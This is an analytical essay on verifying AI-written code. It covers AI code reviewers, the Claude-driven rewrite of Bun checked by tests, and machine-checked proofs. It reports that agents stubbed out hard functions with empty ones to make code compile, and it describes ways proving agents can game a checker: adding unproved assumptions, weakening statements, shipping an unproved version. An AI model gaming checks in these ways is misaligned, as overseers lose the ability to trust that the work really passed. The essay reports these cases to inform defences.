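The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule and called the code correct. Gemini caught the swap every time, so a reviewer from another company can help. None of the four AI reviewers helped with the diagnosis codes.

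Tests that Zietsman wrote for the purpose caught every bug in all three experiments, but he knew where the bugs were, so this is weak evidence about ordinary tests. Each experiment used only five hand-picked functions, so the results can't give a detection rate for real code. The bugs were also planted, so the experiments show gaps in AI reviewers' knowledge but not how often a model would write a mistake that its reviewer then misses. A human reviewer who had never worked with diagnosis codes would presumably have missed the bug involving them too.

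Yang and colleagues' results are weak evidence that AI reviewers miss many of the same bugs. Three reviewers that each found half of the bugs independently would together find 87.5%. When Yang and colleagues used several agents on each review, performance improved by only 4.7%, at 5.55 times the cost. The small gain may have other causes, since some of these arrangements split the work among agents instead of repeating it, and a final step may have discarded correct findings.

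### Checking half a million lines without reading them all

Tests avoid some of these problems if somebody wrote them before the code and independently of it. They give the same result every time, and fatigue doesn't affect them. But a test covers only the cases it runs, unlike a machine-checked proof, which can cover every case the specification describes.

The largest public example of relying on tests is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the rewrite at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. His account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before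 release.

At 400 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines would take about 1,340 hours, or more than 22 weeks of the invented team's reviewing time. The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read. He read "a lot of the code" next to the original but could not have read all of it in 11 days.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the new version without changes. On one Linux system it made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. He merged the new version only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms.

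The Rust compiler provided another check by rejecting ordinary Rust code that uses memory after freeing it, which had been a frequent source of bugs in Bun. It can't rule out such errors in code marked "unsafe", which makes up about 4% of the new version.

Two AI reviewers, also Claude, checked each piece of code without seeing the author's reasoning. Their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. One noticed that a function freed memory while another library was still using it, a bug the compiler had accepted.

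Sumner spent much of his time watching the process. When he told the agents to make everything compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. None of the automatic checks had been set up to catch this, so a person had to notice it. He changed the reviewers' instructions to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which is very few, although it counts only the faults noticed by then. Bun had not yet made a full release of the Rust version, but according to Sumner, Claude Code had been using it since June 17. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

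Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the update happened in the developers' test builds but not in the releases. Anyone comparing the two versions line by line would have seen a match, so a writer and a reviewer could easily make the same mistake. Another fault looks easier to catch by reading. Two AI reviewers let through a temporary number that the agents had left in, even though a comment called it a stand-in. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

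After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with another Claude tool and fixed the problems they found, though Sumner doesn't say how many there were. It also began fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. Claude wrote the fixes and people reviewed them, which is manageable at that volume.

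Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because the old version already defined what the new one should do, and years of work had gone into the tests. For a new feature, a person would have to decide what it should do and write the tests. The port also followed the original's structure so closely that, according to Sumner, anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust. His team could skip most of the reading and still know its own codebase, which would not be true of half a million lines of new code.

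## Machine-checked proof in place of review

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. Unlike Bun's tests, such a proof can cover every input. Some computer scientists want AI to write a proof along with the code, so that people can read the specification instead of the code.

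### The argument and its premises

Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He expects developers to stop looking at AI-generated code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. His summary, *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, adds that people who carefully review AI-generated code by hand don't save much time overall.

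In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura wants to rebuild the foundations of modern software, from cryptography to databases, with proofs included. He created Lean, a programming language in which people can also write and check proofs, so he has an interest in the outcome.

Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. The amount of code grows faster than people's capacity to read it.
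2. People miss defects in the code they do read.
3. Tests and AI reviewers also leave too many defects.
4. AI can write proofs, and a small program can check them cheaply.
5. People can validate a specification with less effort than the code.

De Moura cites Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security library that survived two years of code review, as an example of what people miss. To show that tests can also miss problems, he cites a C compiler written by AI agents, which contains fixed values that satisfy its tests but won't work more generally. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (Congdon, 2025) compares a passing test to an experiment, because one untried input could still show that the code is wrong. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also argues that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it.

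Reading capacity has not fallen behind everywhere. At the company with the doubling target, changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, but at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewing labor grew slightly faster than the number of changes. Good evidence shows that people miss defects, but whether tests and AI reviewers leave too many depends on what the remaining defects cost compared with preventing them. Kleppmann himself writes that for most systems, bugs have been expected to cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, so his case depends on AI making proofs much cheaper.

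### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose a team asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers. The team's specification requires the output to be in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be in the wrong order. The proof is trivial and the checker is right to accept it, but the function is useless.

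Some obvious repairs also fail:

| The output must be in order and... | A wrong function that still passes |
|---|---|
| (nothing else) | Always returns an empty list |
| have the same length as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| contain the same values, ignoring repeats | Turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] |
| contain each value as many times as the input does | None |

The last condition makes the output a rearrangement of the input:

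for every value v, (copies of v in the output) = (copies of v in the input)

For [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] now passes. The agent has to write a function that really sorts, and prove it.

One such function sorts everything after the first number, then inserts the first number in the right place. The proof starts with the empty list, which is already sorted. It then shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered and adds exactly one copy of that number. So if the function works for lists of some length, it also works for lists one longer, and therefore for lists of every length. The checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. No test suite could try every list, since there are 10²⁰ lists of just ten whole numbers between 1 and 100.

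The checker guarantees that the function meets the specification. A person still had to notice that the original specification allowed an empty list. If the team later sorts invoices by date, somebody has to notice that the specification lets two invoices with the same date come out in either order. That may be fine, or another program may depend on their original order. The specification also doesn't limit running time, so a function too slow to use would pass.

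### Can AI write the proofs?

The best-known example of how much work proofs used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann, it had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. At that rate, proving a 200-line change would take one person 100 working days.

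*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code meets it, a task the paper calls vericoding. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while a Lean user has to supply more of the proof.

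Models have improved quickly since then. *P³* (2026) tested a method that plans the code and the proof together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole multi-module codebases. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a proving system around Anthropic's Fable 5. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Opus 5.5 with a verifier that their company develops.

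| Benchmark | AI writes | Language | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks | Code and proof | Lean | 77% | *P³* |
| AlgoVeri, 77 tasks | Code and proof | Lean | 48% | *P³* |
| Vero, 43 codebases | Code and proof | Lean | 63% | Ye and colleagues |
| VERINA and AlgoVeri | Proof or disproof | Lean | 100% | Ganguly and colleagues |
| VeriContest, 1,007 problems | Proof | Rust, translated into Lean | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
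| AEGIS, 2,000 new statements | Proof | Rust, translated into Lean | 53% | Ganguly and colleagues |

The median VeriContest proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes. Five months earlier, the best model had proved only 14% of the problems on its first attempt. The gain came partly from newer models and partly from retries, since the agents could submit a proof up to 40 times and read the checker's errors between attempts. When Serbanuta and colleagues returned to the benchmark's original tool, Verus, and allowed ten attempts, Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, but only 18 of them on the first try. Retries are a fair advantage here because the checker needs almost no resources to reject a bad proof.

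Agents also do well on proofs from existing verification projects. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 tasks taken from VeriSoftBench, a collection of such proofs.

Larger and less familiar tasks are harder. The best agent in the Vero test, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 codebases. Ye and colleagues count only complete codebases because the code may violate a specification that remains unproved. The agents had 90 minutes per codebase, and newer models would probably do better. On the AEGIS statements, the success rate was 84% for edge cases but only 31% for explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and guarantees. AI wrote those statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

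A high acceptance rate can also mean very little, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who hasn't checked what was proved. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier Dafny method with Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs written for HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. About 95% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. The verifier had mainly confirmed that the programs were well formed and would finish. The method's example prompt contained no statement of the expected result, so the model was following instructions.

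AI can therefore write many proofs cheaply when given a good specification. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far their result carries over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

### Can a small checker be trusted?

De Moura wants the trusted part of a proof system to be a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. An AI can then produce any number of invalid steps without harm, because the kernel rejects them. Lean's own presentation (2026) lists several independently written kernels, and a disagreement between them can expose a bug in one.

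Machine checking can still fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that caused Lean to display a bogus proof of the theorem with the check marks of a valid one. The developers have since fixed the bug, and an accidental error in an ordinary proof would be unlikely to trigger it.

An agent that searches for any way to make the checker accept its work is a bigger worry. It might add an unproved assumption or weaken the statement it has to prove. Lean also lets a programmer attach a second version of a function for the machine to run, so an agent could prove one version correct and ship the other. Ye and colleagues use safeguards against such tricks, which rejected the best agent's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to complete. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially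 robust* also warns that formal code can be sloppy.

The defenses are fairly simple. Ganguly and colleagues freeze the statement to be proved before the proving agent starts and allow only approved assumptions. With rules like these and more than one kernel, the proof checker is probably the strongest part of the argument.

### Is the specification easier to read?

Neither Kleppmann nor de Moura shows that specifications take less effort to review than code. Kleppmann says that writing a specification is easier than writing a proof by hand, and de Moura says that it is easier than writing an optimized program. Both are probably right, but a reviewer needs to know whether the specification is easier to read than the code.

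Checking a specification can take more reading than checking the code itself. In Reverse Integer, a problem from VeriContest, the function reverses a number's digits, so that 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. In Serbanuta and colleagues' abridged listings, the code takes 11 lines and the specification about 25. Opus 5.5 added about 150 lines of proof, which nobody has to read.

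That specification is a second program that reverses digits, but for whole numbers of unlimited size. De Moura recommends this shortcut of using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. It saves reading only if the fast program is much more complicated than the slow one.

His own example is more favorable. An AI agent converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem takes three lines and applies at every compression level, to any data smaller than a gigabyte. However, as with the empty list, the theorem would also hold if both functions did nothing, because the data would come back unchanged. The Lean version also passed the library's existing tests, which presumably would have caught functions that did nothing.

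Specifications should therefore save the most reading where the required behavior is simple but the code is complicated, usually to make it run faster. The two sorting conditions stay the same however complicated the sorting method becomes. But the specification for a billing program full of discounts and exceptions has to list them all. If the invented team read a specification for each of its 300 changes, it would have no more time for each specification than it had for the code.

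There is little evidence that people can spot a bad specification. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught only about half of the incorrect assertions, and an assertion about a function's result is a small specification. They also rated how completely each assertion described the function, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the assertion's measured ability to catch bugs (0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ten other developers who thought aloud during the same task often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. That can reveal a clause that contradicts the documentation, but it seems a poor way to notice a case that neither mentions.

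*Viverra* (2026) asked online workers ten multiple-choice questions about C programs, with or without comments that stated proven facts in plain language. With the comments, the workers were faster and answered eight of the ten questions more accurately. But each question was about one of the proven facts, so the comments nearly gave away the answer. The study shows that people can use a correct statement, but it doesn't show whether they can recognize a wrong or missing one.

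### Wrong specifications

A common objection is that nobody has a specification to prove the code against. In evakhoury's *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), a discussion of Kleppmann's post, the commenter joegibbs argued that people don't know exactly what they want, so a formally verified application could still be "completely buggy". He added that fewer people could read the specification than could write the code.

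*Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that sells formal methods, opens with a scenario in which aliens will spare humanity only if people produce a proven version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. People manage it, given enough money. There is at least broad agreement about what a compiler should do, whereas a new billing feature may be described only by a paragraph in a ticket.

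Kleppmann concedes that the challenge will move to defining the specification. He suggests that AI could translate between formal and natural language, and he thinks the risk of losing meaning in translation is manageable. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), based on a roundtable, describes AI inferring specifications from documents, code and bug reports, with developers judging whether those specifications match what users want. On this view, developers must understand specifications well but need not become experts in formal methods.

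AI has so far been worse at writing specifications than at writing proofs. GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable specification for 48% of VeriContest's problems on the first attempt, although newer models may do better. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which AI writes the specification, the code and the proof. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. If the proof tools and the tests were sound, those programs' specifications did not capture the requirement. At the same rates, between 34 and 44 of the invented team's 300 weekly changes would be wrong despite having a valid proof.

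An AI that writes the specification, the code and the proof can misread "once a month" as every 30 days in all three, and the checker will still accept the proof.

The best remedy is to test specifications as well as code. VeriContest tests each specification against correct results, which it must accept, and altered results, which it must reject. An empty list for the input [3, 1, 3] would have been enough to expose the sorting function's weak specification. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications this way and relied mainly on review by an AI agent for the other 349. For 178 of those 349, they reviewed only a sample of 40.

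Trying to prove something can also reveal that it is false. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that no program could meet a specification, or that a reference program violated one, and this exposed errors that manual review had missed. The method can catch specifications that are contradictory or too strict, but it would have missed the weak sorting specification, because a program can easily meet it.

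### Changing requirements and unstated assumptions

Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* notes that people often write specifications after the software exists, and that specifications need updating as the requirements, the code and even the tools change. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a project in which choosing a different data structure meant rewriting several definitions and proofs.

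Rewriting proofs when code changes is manageable if agents can do it easily. If a change breaks a proof, the checker rejects the proof and an agent can write another. But the checker can't detect that a specification is out of date because customers now want something else. It is also unclear how well agents would maintain proofs over years of small changes, because Vero doesn't test this. Agents in Vero sometimes rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the codebase.

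De Moura argues that proving makes every assumption explicit, which is true of assumptions inside the proof. The zlib theorem, for example, states its size limit. In Rust programs translated into Lean, an agent must rule out arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds list access before it can show that the program always returns a result.

Assumptions about the system around the code are harder to catch. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a night of automated testing on lean-zip, a verified library for compressed files. An AI agent ran 16 testing programs in parallel without knowing the code was verified. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a result of 105 million executions with no memory errors in the verified code.

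The tests also found two bugs outside the proofs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. A commenter in bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) objects to that title because the proven code itself had no errors. The objection is fair, but a crash causes the user the same problem wherever the bug is.

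De Moura also claims that if every component has a proof against a shared specification, the whole system is correct by construction. A commenter on regulator's post of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* calls this a mistake. The claim holds only for properties the shared specification covers. Two components can each behave as specified and still wait for each other forever, or together need more memory than the machine has.

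### Cheaper checks, and proof for critical parts

A team can use formal methods without attempting a full proof. Galois' *a foundation for high-assurance solutions* ranks them by difficulty and advises companies to target the components that matter most.

A type system, one of the easier forms of machine checking, stops a program from using a customer's name where it needs a price. Type systems and static analyzers don't need a specification of what the particular program should do, so teams can use them on every change. But this also means they can't check whether the program does what it was meant to do.

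Property-based testing comes closer to proof. The team writes down the two sorting conditions, and a tool runs the function on thousands of random lists to look for a violation. The team has to think just as hard about the specification but doesn't have to write a proof. The tool may miss a rare case that a proof would cover, though that seems a reasonable trade for most software.

A partial proof can be useful too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that chose properties of three real codebases, wrote the specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human effort. The agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, which were worth fixing whether or not the theorems described the whole program. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a lighter approach, in which developers did not read the code that AI wrote for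 a simulation. They relied on a careful specification and on checks that certain conditions stayed true. They found this sufficient, but it was only one small project.

Full proof makes the most sense for software that has a stable definition and many users. De Moura's examples include cryptography, compression, file formats and network protocols. He reports that Amazon has used Lean to verify the engine that decides who may access what in its Cedar system. An error in such code can affect millions of people, and getting one specification right benefits all of them.

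Proving only the critical parts would reduce the review load only slightly, though it would reduce the harm from escaped defects much more. Suppose a tenth of the invented team's 300 weekly changes touch critical code and need no reading once AI has proved them. At 30 minutes each, the other 270 would still take 135 hours a week to review, but the team has only 60 hours for review.

### What proof can't do for a team

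Even a perfect proof would replace only part of code review. About three quarters of the defects in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study did not affect how the software visibly behaved. A proof about behavior can't find confusing names or a design that will make the next change harder. Requiring proofs may also encourage some kinds of poor code. In five cases in the Vero test, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler but less efficient one. The code met all the specifications, but a colleague might well have objected that it was slower.

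A proof also can't establish that a change is worth making. The agent can prove that a discount applies as specified, but someone still has to decide whether customers should get it.

A proof also doesn't spread knowledge of the code. This may not matter if Kleppmann's comparison with compilers holds, since few developers understand the machine code their programs become. But those developers can read the source code, which determines what the machine code does. A specification could serve the same purpose if it covered everything the team cared about. If it covers only a few properties, the team may have to change or repair the program without anyone knowing how the rest of it works.

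Responsibility also stays with people. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, and answers that formal specifications at least make the decision explicit and open to audit. A named person can approve a specification just as she can approve code, but she is then responsible for everything it leaves out.
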